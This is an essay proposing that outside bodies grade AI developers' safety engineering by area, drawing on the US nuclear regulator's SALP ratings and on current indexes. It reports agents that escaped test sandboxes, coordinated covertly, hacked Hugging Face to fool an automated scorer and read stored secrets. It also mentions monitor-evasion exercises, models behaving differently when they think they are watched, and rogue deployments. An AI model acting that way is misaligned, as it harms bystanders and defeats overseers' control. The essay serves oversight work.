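# Rating AI Developers' Safety Engineering by Functional Area

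## What rating a developer's safety engineering by area means

A rating of safety engineering by functional area is a set of grades, one for each part of an AI developer's safety work, that an outside body gives at regular intervals. A developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability. Safety engineering is the technical and organisational work a developer does to find, prevent and contain dangerous behaviour or misuse of its models. A functional area is a part of that work with its own staff, records and outputs, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, containing test environments, or responding to incidents. The US nuclear regulator graded power plants by area from 1980 to 1998 under its Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). AI developers already receive some grades, for instance in the AI Safety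 Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

Four features define the rating. The rater, the body that gives the grades, is independent of the developer. It repeats the full rating of a developer at a fixed interval, called the rating cycle, so that readers can see whether an area has improved or declined. It grades each area separately, on a scale whose levels are defined by what a rater must observe in that area, and works out any overall grade from the area grades. It grades the organisation's practice, meaning what staff and systems do on an ordinary working day.

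Of these, practice is the easiest to overlook, because documents are much easier to obtain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of all twelve developers that had published one, using 65 criteria. Such scores are useful for judging whether companies have made sensible promises, but a developer could do well on all 65 criteria without running its monitoring software.

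The fixed cycle can leave grades out of date between reviews. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because models and the software around them keep changing. They propose combining periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Working practices probably change more slowly than models, so a grade for practice should stay accurate longer than a test result, though how much longer is unknown at a fast-growing company.

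### One practice, five kinds of report

The monitoring of internal AI agents illustrates how a rating differs from related kinds of assessment. Agents are models that carry out long chains of actions on a computer, and developers run them inside their own networks to write code, run experiments and take tests. To monitor them, developers use software that checks the agents' actions, and often their written reasoning, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Someone then has to receive the alert, understand it and have the authority to stop the run.

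A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator would report how often the model misbehaves in a test, or how well it evades a monitor. Evaluators can also attack the monitor itself. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and assesses their risks, includes a March 2026 exercise against Anthropic's internal agent monitoring in its *Featured Research* list. The industry mostly means model evaluation when it talks about outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm claims about safety or add evidence to them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, covers checking a developer's testing, testing by other methods and lending expertise, and explicitly excludes broader auditing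 and regulatory compliance.

An auditor checking a developer's claim would report whether it is true, but the developer chooses the claim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that before July 2026 the company monitored many of its frontier training runs and a significant majority of its internal coding agents' work. An auditor might have confirmed both statements, even though the monitors did not run on the security tests in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment that July.

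Brundage and colleagues want audits to judge a company's practices against standards as well as check its claims. An audit that broad would involve most of the same work as a rating, and the line between the two is blurry. The four "AI Assurance Levels" the group proposes describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked, and so how far a reader should trust the audit. The levels in a rating, by contrast, describe how good the developer is, in a form readers can compare with its previous grade or a competitor's.

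When a body certifies a developer's monitoring, it attests that the monitoring met a written standard on a certain date. A developer either has the certificate or doesn't, so a customer can't use it to distinguish a developer that barely met the standard from one that far exceeded it.

Self-assessments come from the people who know the work best and have the most to lose. OpenAI's August account was franker than a sceptic might have expected, since much of what the public knows about the gap in the company's monitoring comes from it, but it came out after the damage was done. The incentives are worse before a release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that the company can meet its release date.

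On an invented four-level scale, a rater might lower a developer's monitoring of internal agents from level 3 to level 2. The rater would explain that the monitor catches most of the misbehaviour the rater planted, but does not run on security tests. The rater would also report that on-call staff closed two alerts in the past cycle without telling the team that owned the agents, and that nobody on the night shift could say who was allowed to stop a run. Only the test with planted misbehaviour resembles a model evaluation, and it evaluates the monitor rather than the agents.

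The closest existing work is probably METR's assessment of whole companies. METR (2025) set out a plan to assess each company periodically "as an entity", rather than assessing a single model, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was the pilot, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. It used non-public information to examine the capabilities, alignment (the degree to which a model does what its developer intends) and monitoring of the companies' most advanced models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. The pilot therefore provides an outside judgement about risk at the level of the organisation.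 A rating would add a grade for each company in each area and repeat the grading in later rounds.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, in environments it believed were sealed off from the internet. Agents escaped, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion a day later and disclosed what had happened on 21 July.

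Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to fool it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, says the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

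The rest of this account is about people and procedures rather than models. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios reports that on 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after agent activity had knocked out an internal service, the security team opened an incident, repaired the service and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not know of the message board or understand what it meant, although the internal team had seen an agent using it more than a month earlier.

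Pre-release tests would not have covered the model that drove most of the attack, because it was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. METR (2026) did evaluate the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, and published the results on 26 June, the day before the alert that staff let pass. OpenAI had given METR the model, its raw reasoning, a guide to running it and answers to a questionnaire. An evaluator could do excellent work with those materials without learning who at OpenAI responds to alerts.

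Brundage and colleagues call this sort of mistake an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole organisation from one component, here the model. OpenAI's own follow-up suggests how large the error can be. When the company added the safeguards from its public product, the usual software and instructions, to the same kind of test, its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. By that measure, most of the risk depended on the safeguards OpenAI chose to put around the model, and it had chosen to use fewer in its internal tests.

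Model tests also miss some of the failures they are meant to catch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in the week of the disclosure, describes kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed and that appeared when staff used a long-running model internally. The company paused access. There is also evidence that models behave differently for different audiences. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes experiments in which the research lab Transluce gave a model the same tasks while presenting itself under different identities. The model gave more cautious answers to people it took for AI lab employees, though the effects were small on average.

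A rating might not have prevented the break-in. The agents used previously unknown security flaws in an environment that OpenAI had tested and validated, and a rater would probably not have found them. OpenAI's training had also rewarded some of the agents' behaviour, which is a fault in the model that good model tests should look for. But a rater could have found the gap in monitoring coverage in the spring by asking for a list of unmonitored runs, which is an ordinary request for an inspector. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

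METR's outside investigation did not fill this gap either, because its researchers studied the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI's handling of the incident and planned repairs were out of scope. The public still depends largely on the company's word for what the on-call staff knew and why they let the tests run. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rating of practice would have to determine whether people follow such a rule at three in the morning in a busy month. The same question applies to other companies, since Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

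### Who would use the grades

A developer's board has the most direct use for ratings by area. Directors approve budgets and can delay a training run, but they mostly hear about safety work from the executives whose schedule it could delay. If the developer got a low grade for incident response and a high one for capability testing, the grades would help directors decide where to send money and staff, and whether to let a larger model go ahead before the weak area improves.

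A regulator would use the grades to decide where to inspect, and how often. The alternative is to start after the harm, as California did when its attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. According to the suit, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A court may take years to resolve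 the dispute. With two or three cycles of grades for monitoring, a regulator would at least have known which company to inspect first.

Insurers have to decide whether to cover a developer, at what price and with which exclusions. Some now exclude AI-related harm altogether because they have so little information about the risk. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply the standardised data that underwriters lack. Area grades might suit an underwriter better than a single verdict, since a policy against data theft depends on different parts of the safety work than a policy against damage by runaway agents.

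Customers, especially governments and large firms, would use the ratings to decide whether to buy from a developer and how much access to give its agents. Few of them can examine a frontier developer themselves. Purchasing power has limits, though, because a bystander, such as Hugging Face in OpenAI's tests, has no contract to withhold.

Some engineers would read the grades just to decide where to work. A grade could also settle an argument about priorities inside the company. For example, a monitoring team that wants its software to run on every test has to persuade colleagues who want results quickly, and it could cite an outside finding that coverage is poor.

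### What has to be true for the grades to be worth having

All of these decisions depend on the grade, so the grade must be reliable. First, the rater must be able to see the practice, because a rater who sees only what the developer selects is again auditing the developer's chosen claims. Such access is disputed. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to some internal systems and staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' objections that the assessors could not read internal messages and that only some could talk to employees at all. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

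Different raters must also give the same or nearly the same grade on the same evidence. Without this rater agreement, a change from level 3 to level 2 might reflect only a new inspector. Krywko notes that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare even for tests of model capabilities, and scoring a test is less subjective than judging whether an on-call rota works.

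The hardest condition to meet is predictive validity, which is how well grades forecast later accidents or failures. Raters can agree perfectly and still be grading the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk. Testing predictive validity would require comparing past grades with later failures, but with so few frontier developers, disasters on the scale of July 2026 will hopefully stay too rare for that. Smaller losses of control may be common enough, if the figure of 80 in California's complaint is representative, but they are also the events a developer can most easily keep to itself.

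## The US nuclear regulator's area ratings, 1980 to 1998

The Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP) was a long trial of rating safety work by area. Unusually for a rater, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant and could order a plant to shut down. A private rater of AI developers would have neither advantage unless a law or contract provided it, so it would probably have missed anything that SALP missed.

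### Origins and aims

In October 1978 NRC staff asked the agency's commissioners to approve a two-year trial of ways to evaluate the companies that ran nuclear plants. The staff wanted to judge how well each company met the rules and avoided events serious enough to report. They designed the trial but never ran it, because a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979.

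After the accident, the NRC included a broader version in its plan for reform. Stello (1980), in *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance*, gave the new scheme five aims: to identify unacceptable performance, improve the plants' performance, improve the NRC's inspections, help the NRC decide where to use its resources, and get its regional offices to judge plants by one national standard.

Under the original plan, a board of inspectors and supervisors in each region would meet twice a year and mark each area of a plant's work for more, less or unchanged inspection. A group of senior managers from NRC headquarters would check that the regions were consistent, and could recommend sanctions. But headquarters soon let the regional offices take the lead because they were better placed to run the scheme, as officials recalled in NRC's *Briefing on Inspection Criteria, Evolution of Assessment,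 and SALP System* (1996). That choice probably caused much of the later trouble over consistency.

Norelius (1988), who chaired the SALP board for the Midwest, sent utilities a revised manual that no longer listed finding unacceptable performance among SALP's aims. The NRC now left that to its enforcement process, so that staff could act without waiting for a grade.

### How a plant got its grades

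Under the 1988 manual, the evidence came from ordinary inspections. Resident inspectors saw the plant's control room almost daily, and specialists visited from the regional office and headquarters. The NRC did not expect staff to do extra inspections just to fill in the SALP criteria. That kept the added work fairly small, but it also meant that a board knew little about an area inspectors had seldom visited.

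A working plant had seven areas:

- plant operations
- radiological controls
- maintenance and surveillance (the routine testing of equipment)
- emergency preparedness
- security
- engineering and technical support
- safety assessment and quality verification, meaning how well the plant found and fixed its own problems

The board considered seven criteria in each area, including management control, the plant's enforcement record, staffing and training. A table in the manual described each criterion at each level. For vacancies, a Category 1 plant filled key posts as a priority, a Category 2 plant usually filled them in a reasonable time, and a Category 3 plant left them empty for long periods. An inspector could check this in personnel records. Many other entries were vaguer. For example, a plant's understanding of technical issues was "generally apparent" in Category 2 and "frequently lacking"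 in Category 3, and reasonable people could easily disagree about which phrase applied.

Regional staff combined the inspectors' written contributions into a draft report, which went to the board without suggested grades. The board needed at least six members and generally had no more than nine. A senior regional manager chaired it, and the plant's senior resident inspector and headquarters project manager each had a vote. Members discussed each area, tried to reach a consensus, and set the grade by majority vote.

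Under the manual, boards could not weigh the criteria numerically or use the NRC's performance indicators, which counted events such as automatic shutdowns and failures of safety systems. The NRC wanted experienced people to judge how much each finding mattered. If performance had clearly changed towards the end of the period, the board could add that it was improving or declining.

| Grade | What the board had to find | NRC inspection |
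|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Management closely involved, ample resources, performance well above requirements | Could fall |
| Category 2 | Good management attention, adequate resources, performance above requirements | Stayed normal |
| Category 3 | Too little management attention, strained or badly used resources, performance barely above the minimum | Rose |

The regional administrator could change the report before sending it to the utility. The NRC and the utility then discussed it at a meeting, normally held at the plant, that the public could watch. The utility had 30 days to reply in writing, and its reply had to include a plan for any area in Category 3. The NRC had another 30 days to issue the final report, which included the utility's full reply. If the NRC had corrected a page, it left the original in the report with a line through it and gave the reason.

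The procedure was supposed to take 150 days from the end of the review period. Since the normal rating cycle was 15 months, the final report could cover events that were 20 months old. The NRC shortened the cycle to about 12 months for a plant with several Category 3 grades and could lengthen it to 18 months for a clearly superior plant.

The NRC also continually raised its standard to reflect the industry's improvements, according to the manual, so a plant's grades from different years were not directly comparable. A plant that received a 2 in every cycle might have been getting safer at the same pace as other plants.

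### The 1989 review

The NRC's internal auditors examined the scheme in *OIG Review of NRC's Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance Program (SALP)* (Office of the Inspector General, 1989). They worked at headquarters and in three of the five regions between September 1987 and October 1988. They interviewed NRC officials and managers from three recently graded utilities, observed board meetings and presentations to utilities, and compared fifteen reports, five from each of those regions. These methods could show how the NRC ran SALP but not whether the grades were right.

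The auditors thought SALP was worth having. It told utilities where the NRC saw weaknesses and gave the agency a basis for directing its inspectors. To produce a report, specialists from different parts of the NRC had to combine what they knew about a plant. The reports were also the only public ratings of plants based on first-hand inspection. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body, also rated plants but kept the results private.

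Most of the faults the auditors found came from weak management. For example, the regions published different information. The northeastern region printed the number of hours inspectors had spent on each area. The southeastern region gave its boards the hours but kept them out of the reports, because a utility might dispute the figures or assume that the areas with the most hours mattered most. The midwestern region had just begun to collect this data. Outsiders compared plants across regions anyway, and one trade newsletter printed averaged SALP grades next to the plants' operating costs.

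Headquarters was responsible for keeping the regions consistent but had budgeted half of one person's time for the job. One coordinator left after ten months and the next soon afterwards. In October 1988 nobody held the post.

Only four of the fifteen reports met the 150-day schedule. On average the regions ran over by 21 to 52 days, and the auditors couldn't tell whether the staff were slow or the schedule was unrealistic.

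A more serious finding was that after eight years the NRC could not show whether SALP grades influenced where inspectors spent their time, which was one of the scheme's main purposes. The grades were supposed to shift inspectors from strong areas to weak ones, and they may have done so. But each region tracked inspectors' hours differently, and unplanned inspections after accidents and breakdowns made the figures even harder to interpret.

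A rater could avoid all of these problems with a fixed report format, a properly staffed central office and a record of what changed after each grade. The NRC agreed to track its inspection hours but refused to impose a uniform format, which it thought would make the regions less flexible. It worked on consistency in other ways. By 1996 observers were attending and criticising about half of all board meetings, and each board's chair had to observe at least one board meeting in another region every 18 months.

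### The missing failing grade

Category 3, the lowest grade a plant could get, still meant acceptable performance. The NRC reasoned that it would shut a plant down before performance became unacceptable. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for failing to meet NRC requirements. The SALP board later judged the areas behind the shutdown, including plant operations, unacceptable, but had no grade for that. The agency's published summary marked those areas "N", the same letter it used when inspectors had seen too little to form a view, so a reader could easily have mistaken a failure for a lack of evidence.

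Peach Bottom's earlier grades, which the NRC Office of the Inspector General printed in an appendix, suggest another problem with SALP. The plant received a 2 for operations in all seven ratings from 1980 to 1986. Its 3s for security and quality programmes in the last report before the shutdown gave some warning, but a reader who looked only at the operations grade would have had no reason to expect the NRC to close the plant within a year.

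The regions also differed in how they treated plants during long shutdowns. The northeastern region kept grading them, the midwestern region recorded that a period had passed without grades, and the Tennessee Valley Authority's closed plants in the Southeast got no assessment. Under the northeastern region's policy, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had been closed since 1979, received a Category 1 for operations for the year to September 1982.

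The oddest case was the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, which had been shut since April 1986. In late June 1988 senior NRC managers, who met twice a year to discuss the plants that worried them most, kept Pilgrim in the lowest group on their list because of "significant weaknesses". About a week later the SALP board gave it mostly 2s. The *Cape Cod Times* reported the higher grades and the list of worst plants in the same article. NRC officials told the auditors that the two judgements didn't conflict because the programmes were unrelated. A plant can make good progress on its repairs and still not be ready to restart, but both judgements were meant to determine how much inspection Pilgrim needed, and they implied different amounts.

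The auditors recommended an "unacceptable" grade only for plants that were already shut because of poor performance. NRC managers rejected the recommendation, and in 1990 the commissioners voted against an "unacceptable" category. Staff explained at the 1996 briefing that the NRC would act against a dangerous plant immediately, and a failing grade six months later would only record what had already happened. The agency also decided to suspend SALP for a plant during a shutdown, which ended the disagreement between regions.

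This argument is reasonable for a body that can close a plant, but it fails for a private rater, which can't stop a training run and may have no stronger way to object than a failing grade. The decision caused a problem even for the NRC, because the bottom category had to mean both "acceptable" and "we are worried". By 1996 the official definition of Category 3 covered plants that had not shown a clear understanding of the safety implications of significant issues. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, asked how that could be acceptable, and staff conceded that the sentence needed work. One senior official compared the grade to a passing C from a teenager whose parents think he could do better.

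### The 1993 revision and the industry's complaints

The NRC overhauled the scheme in 1993, after two years of discussion. NRC's *Implementing the Revised Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP) Program* (1993) cut the seven areas to four: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. Plant support combined radiological controls, emergency preparedness and security with chemistry and fire protection. Boards would now consider safety assessment within every area and give most weight to the last six months of the period. A single report, due after about 45 days, replaced the draft and final reports.

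The revision also took away the resident inspector's vote. Boards now consisted of four senior managers, reduced to three from late 1995. Utilities had complained that their resident's opinion could decide an important grade. Residents still supplied evidence and answered the board's questions. The change probably protected plants from a single inspector's grudge, and may have protected the NRC from an inspector who had become too friendly. But the person who knew the plant best no longer voted on its ratings. Anyone rating AI developers would face the same choice about whether to give an embedded assessor a vote.

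*Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (Taylor, 1996) reviewed the first two years of the new version and estimated that it took 20 to 25% less staff effort. In fiscal 1995 the NRC issued 44 reports. Seven sites got a 1 in all four areas, and six sites had at least one 3. The NRC extended the cycle for the all-1 sites to 24 months and planned to inspect them less. This made sense for an agency with a limited budget, but if a board had rated a site too generously, the NRC would take longer to discover the mistake.

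The NRC also asked for public comments and received 22 responses, 21 from utilities that together ran about two-thirds of the country's plants and one from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group. No state, public interest group or private citizen replied, so the comments show what the graded companies thought of the grades but very little about whether the public found them useful. About two-thirds of the respondents considered the 1993 changes an improvement. All 14 who answered a question about public understanding said it had not improved.

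The main complaint was about the numerical scores, which eleven respondents wanted the NRC to drop while keeping the written assessment, because outsiders treated 1, 2 and 3 as good, fair and fail. The scores affected utilities' finances, so the companies had an interest in playing them down. The companies also argued that the scores were opinions. Respondents split six to six on whether documented facts supported the reports' conclusions, and one commented that a utility couldn't reproduce the scores from the data.

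Some other objections are hard to dismiss, whatever their motive. Several respondents called the plant support grade meaningless because it averaged unrelated things. They seem to be right, since a single 2 could describe a plant with excellent radiation protection and poor security. Yankee Atomic complained that SALP reports were slow, mostly repeated what the company already knew, and prompted inspections at the end of each period just to supply material for the report.

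Southern Nuclear objected that NRC staff used the grades to press utilities to do more than the regulations required. They did, and that was partly the purpose of the scheme, since the manual counted performance beyond the rules as a measure of a company's commitment to safety. There is a fair legal question about whether a regulator should apply such pressure without writing a rule, but it would matter much less for a private rater, which has no rules to enforce.

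Some utilities defended the ratings. Niagara Mohawk said they gave valuable feedback, and Virginia Electric and Power thought the process was fair and objective. The commissioners had been hearing requests to abolish the scores for more than seven years, and each time they decided that the scores' benefits outweighed the harm.

### Maine Yankee, Millstone and late warnings

In 1996 the NRC sent a special team to independently assess the safety of Maine Yankee, a plant that the regional office regularly inspected and graded. After seeing the team's results, the commissioners realised they needed to better understand how the regular assessments worked, so they held a briefing on 16 December 1996. Jackson opened it by asking why the NRC's assessments hadn't given an earlier warning, a question that had come up at several plants.

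Later in the meeting she asked about Millstone in Connecticut, where serious problems had come to light that year. Officials answered that the NRC had known about many of them and had taken numerous enforcement actions, but it had trusted the company's programmes to correct the problems and had not put the evidence together soon enough. When staff had looked back at earlier cases, they had similarly found that the individual findings were already in the inspection reports but nobody had combined them into a picture of the plant. SALP existed partly to do that, so this counts as a serious failure of execution.

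Officials also described a gap that better execution of SALP would not have closed. Since the 1970s the NRC had shifted its inspections towards daily operations. Resident inspectors had no training in plant design, and for five or ten years they had not focused on whether plants still matched the design on which their licences depended. SALP gave every plant an engineering grade throughout that time, but the grade mostly covered engineers' support for operations. Someone who saw a good engineering grade would have assumed that the NRC had checked the design. Any rating by area can mislead in this way, because the area's name covers more than the rater has inspected. A good grade for monitoring at an AI developer would be just as misleading if the rater had never asked which runs were left unmonitored.

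Delay is another fault that better management could reduce but not remove. A rater has to watch for months before it can describe ordinary practice, and a company can get much worse in the meantime. The 1993 emphasis on the last six months made SALP grades more current but based them on less evidence. The NRC also ran shorter reviews every six months, and its senior managers could put a declining plant on their list between grades. By 1996 there were so many overlapping assessments that Commissioner Nils Diaz said he was confused by them and was sure the public was too.

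Broad levels also hide changes in performance. In the agency's October 1987 summary for the Northeast, 17 of the 23 entries had a 2 for operations, five had a 1, and none had a 3 (the other was Peach Bottom's "N"). Kenneth Rogers, another commissioner, pointed out that a plant would get the same grade whether it was steady in the middle of Category 3, improving near the bottom of it, or declining. From 1993 boards no longer attached a trend to the grade, though they were still supposed to discuss a clear trend in the text. Officials said that decline had also become harder to spot as the industry improved, because plants had fewer of the shutdowns and equipment failures that had previously revealed it.

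The longest argument at the briefing was about the role of judgement in the ratings. On the three-member boards, two managers fairly often voted for one grade and the third for another. The third usually agreed after discussion, and if not, the regional administrator decided. Diaz wanted more precise criteria and plainer language. He had read about ten reports and found that they used terms like "weakness" and "lack of sensitivity" instead of saying what the company had failed to do. Rogers replied that no list of conditions could define a 2 or a 3, and that no set of numbers would show unambiguously how much safety margin a plant had left.

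Rogers was probably right about the margin, since the NRC would hardly have needed boards if a few measurements could capture it. But Diaz's complaint about language still holds, because a board that relies on judgement can state exactly what it saw and why it mattered.

Jackson ended the meeting by asking staff for proposals to detect declining plants earlier, make the NRC's assessments more objective, and draw sharper lines between the categories and between acceptable and unacceptable performance. She also asked for better use of the available data, more attention to plant design, and more use of risk analysis. The first two requests are hard to satisfy together because early signs of decline are usually ambiguous, and a rater that insists on objective proof must wait for it. The NRC suspended SALP in 1998 and later replaced it with the Reactor Oversight Process.

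## The ratings AI developers receive now

Unlike the NRC, the organisations that grade AI developers have no right to inspect the companies they grade, so they rely mostly on what those companies publish and the answers they agree to give. The organisations also grade quite different parts of a developer's work, which alone can cause a developer to rank well with one rater and badly with another.

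### How the AI Safety Index is made

The best-known rating is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year. The fourth and latest edition, released in July 2026, covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral of France, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The Institute chose companies mainly for how capable their models are, and made sure to include at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

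Institute staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator, for example, is whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. Most of the evidence is public and comes from safety documents, research papers, results on standard tests, interviews and press reports. The staff also sent each company 35 questions about matters that companies seldom discuss in public, such as their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, more than five weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

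Seven outside experts then grade the companies. Six are academics, and the seventh runs a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer grades the domains they know about, from A+ to F, against an absolute standard rather than the other companies. The Institute sets no weights for the topics within a domain, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mostly on whistleblowing and another mostly on the company's legal structure. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get the overall grade.

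Unlike a SALP board's vote, averaging doesn't require the graders to discuss their differences. The Future of Life Institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether a company got a C because every grader thought it mediocre or because high and low grades averaged out.

### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
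|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
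| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three leaders got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, meaning their preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. In Risk Assessment, reviewers noted that no company had run trials with people to measure how much its flagship model helps someone cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to internal use, and it admitted that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. In the month of the break-in, the Institute recommended that OpenAI assess such risks before broad internal use.

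Small changes in these grades mean very little. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In the new edition it scored 2.28 and received a C, although the text calls 2.28 a C+ in one place. A scale with thirteen steps can turn a difference of 0.03 into a lower grade, which is the opposite problem to that of SALP's three broad categories.

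### What the 37 indicators measure

The Institute sets out to grade responsible behaviour in general, which is a wider subject than safety engineering. Sorting the indicators by what they measure gives roughly this division:

| Kind | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering practice, including its organisation | 18 | Dangerous-capability tests; trials of human misuse; independent review of tests; outside testing before release; rewards for reporting flaws; safeguards against harmful retraining; watermarking of AI output; user privacy; four parts of the safety framework; internal monitoring; safety research; support for outside research; company structure; quality of whistleblowing policy; reporting culture |
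| Disclosure | 8 | Openness about how testers draw out a model's abilities; published plan for existential risk; openness of whistleblowing policy; standing instructions given to models; specifications of intended behaviour; reports to the G7; answering the Institute's survey; incident reporting |
| Policy positions | 6 | Military work; signing the EU code of practice; the 2024 Seoul safety commitments; endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence; leaders' statements on extreme risk; lobbying on safety laws |
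| Outcomes | 5 | Four sets of benchmark results; record of serious incidents |

Some indicators could go in other categories. The one on incidents, for example, also covers how the company responded. The count of 18 is also generous, because only nine of those indicators concern what a developer does to test, guard or monitor its own models and products. Of the rest, four grade a written framework, three concern governance and two concern research.

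Internal monitoring is the only indicator that comes close to covering what went wrong at OpenAI in July. The Institute puts it under Existential Safety, and it would account for about 4% of the company's overall grade if a reviewer weighted that domain's indicators evenly. No indicator is devoted to containing test environments.

The domains don't match teams inside a company either. The Current Harms domain combines benchmark scores, watermarking, privacy and defence contracts, so Meta's board couldn't tell from the D- which department to fix. Utilities had much the same complaint about SALP's plant support grade.

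The choice of content also affects the ranking. Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks are the two domains closest to safety engineering. If a reader averages only those, using the Institute's values for the letter grades, xAI scores 0.85 and rises from seventh place to fifth, above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which each score 0.35. The top four keep their order, with 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.3 for OpenAI, 2.15 for Google DeepMind and 1.5 for Meta. The Institute seems to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, so an F can mean any score below 0.7. If so, xAI would still be fifth whatever the exact scores were.

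xAI's conduct is the same in both rankings. Its low place in the full ranking comes partly from an F for Current Harms, where a reviewer cited reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors. A parent choosing a chatbot should care about such harms and would be better off with the full ranking, but a regulator deciding whose capability tests to inspect might prefer the narrow one.

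The narrow ranking is hardly an endorsement of xAI, though. A reviewer found "gaping holes" in its testing, and it leads Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud partly because it had published a safety framework and they had not. Reviewers considered the framework's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

A rater therefore has to decide what to include before it calculates an overall grade, and that decision can affect the grade as much as the evidence does. The Institute at least publishes the domain grades, so readers can make a different choice about what to include.

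### SaferAI's marks for written promises

SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management, grades much less but explains its marks in much more detail. Its study of the twelve safety frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, divides the 65 criteria into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earns less than "we will".

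Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two more checked them for consistency. SaferAI then published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so anyone who thinks a score is unfair can find the passage it was based on. Readers can't do this with the AI Safety Index because the grades behind it are confidential.

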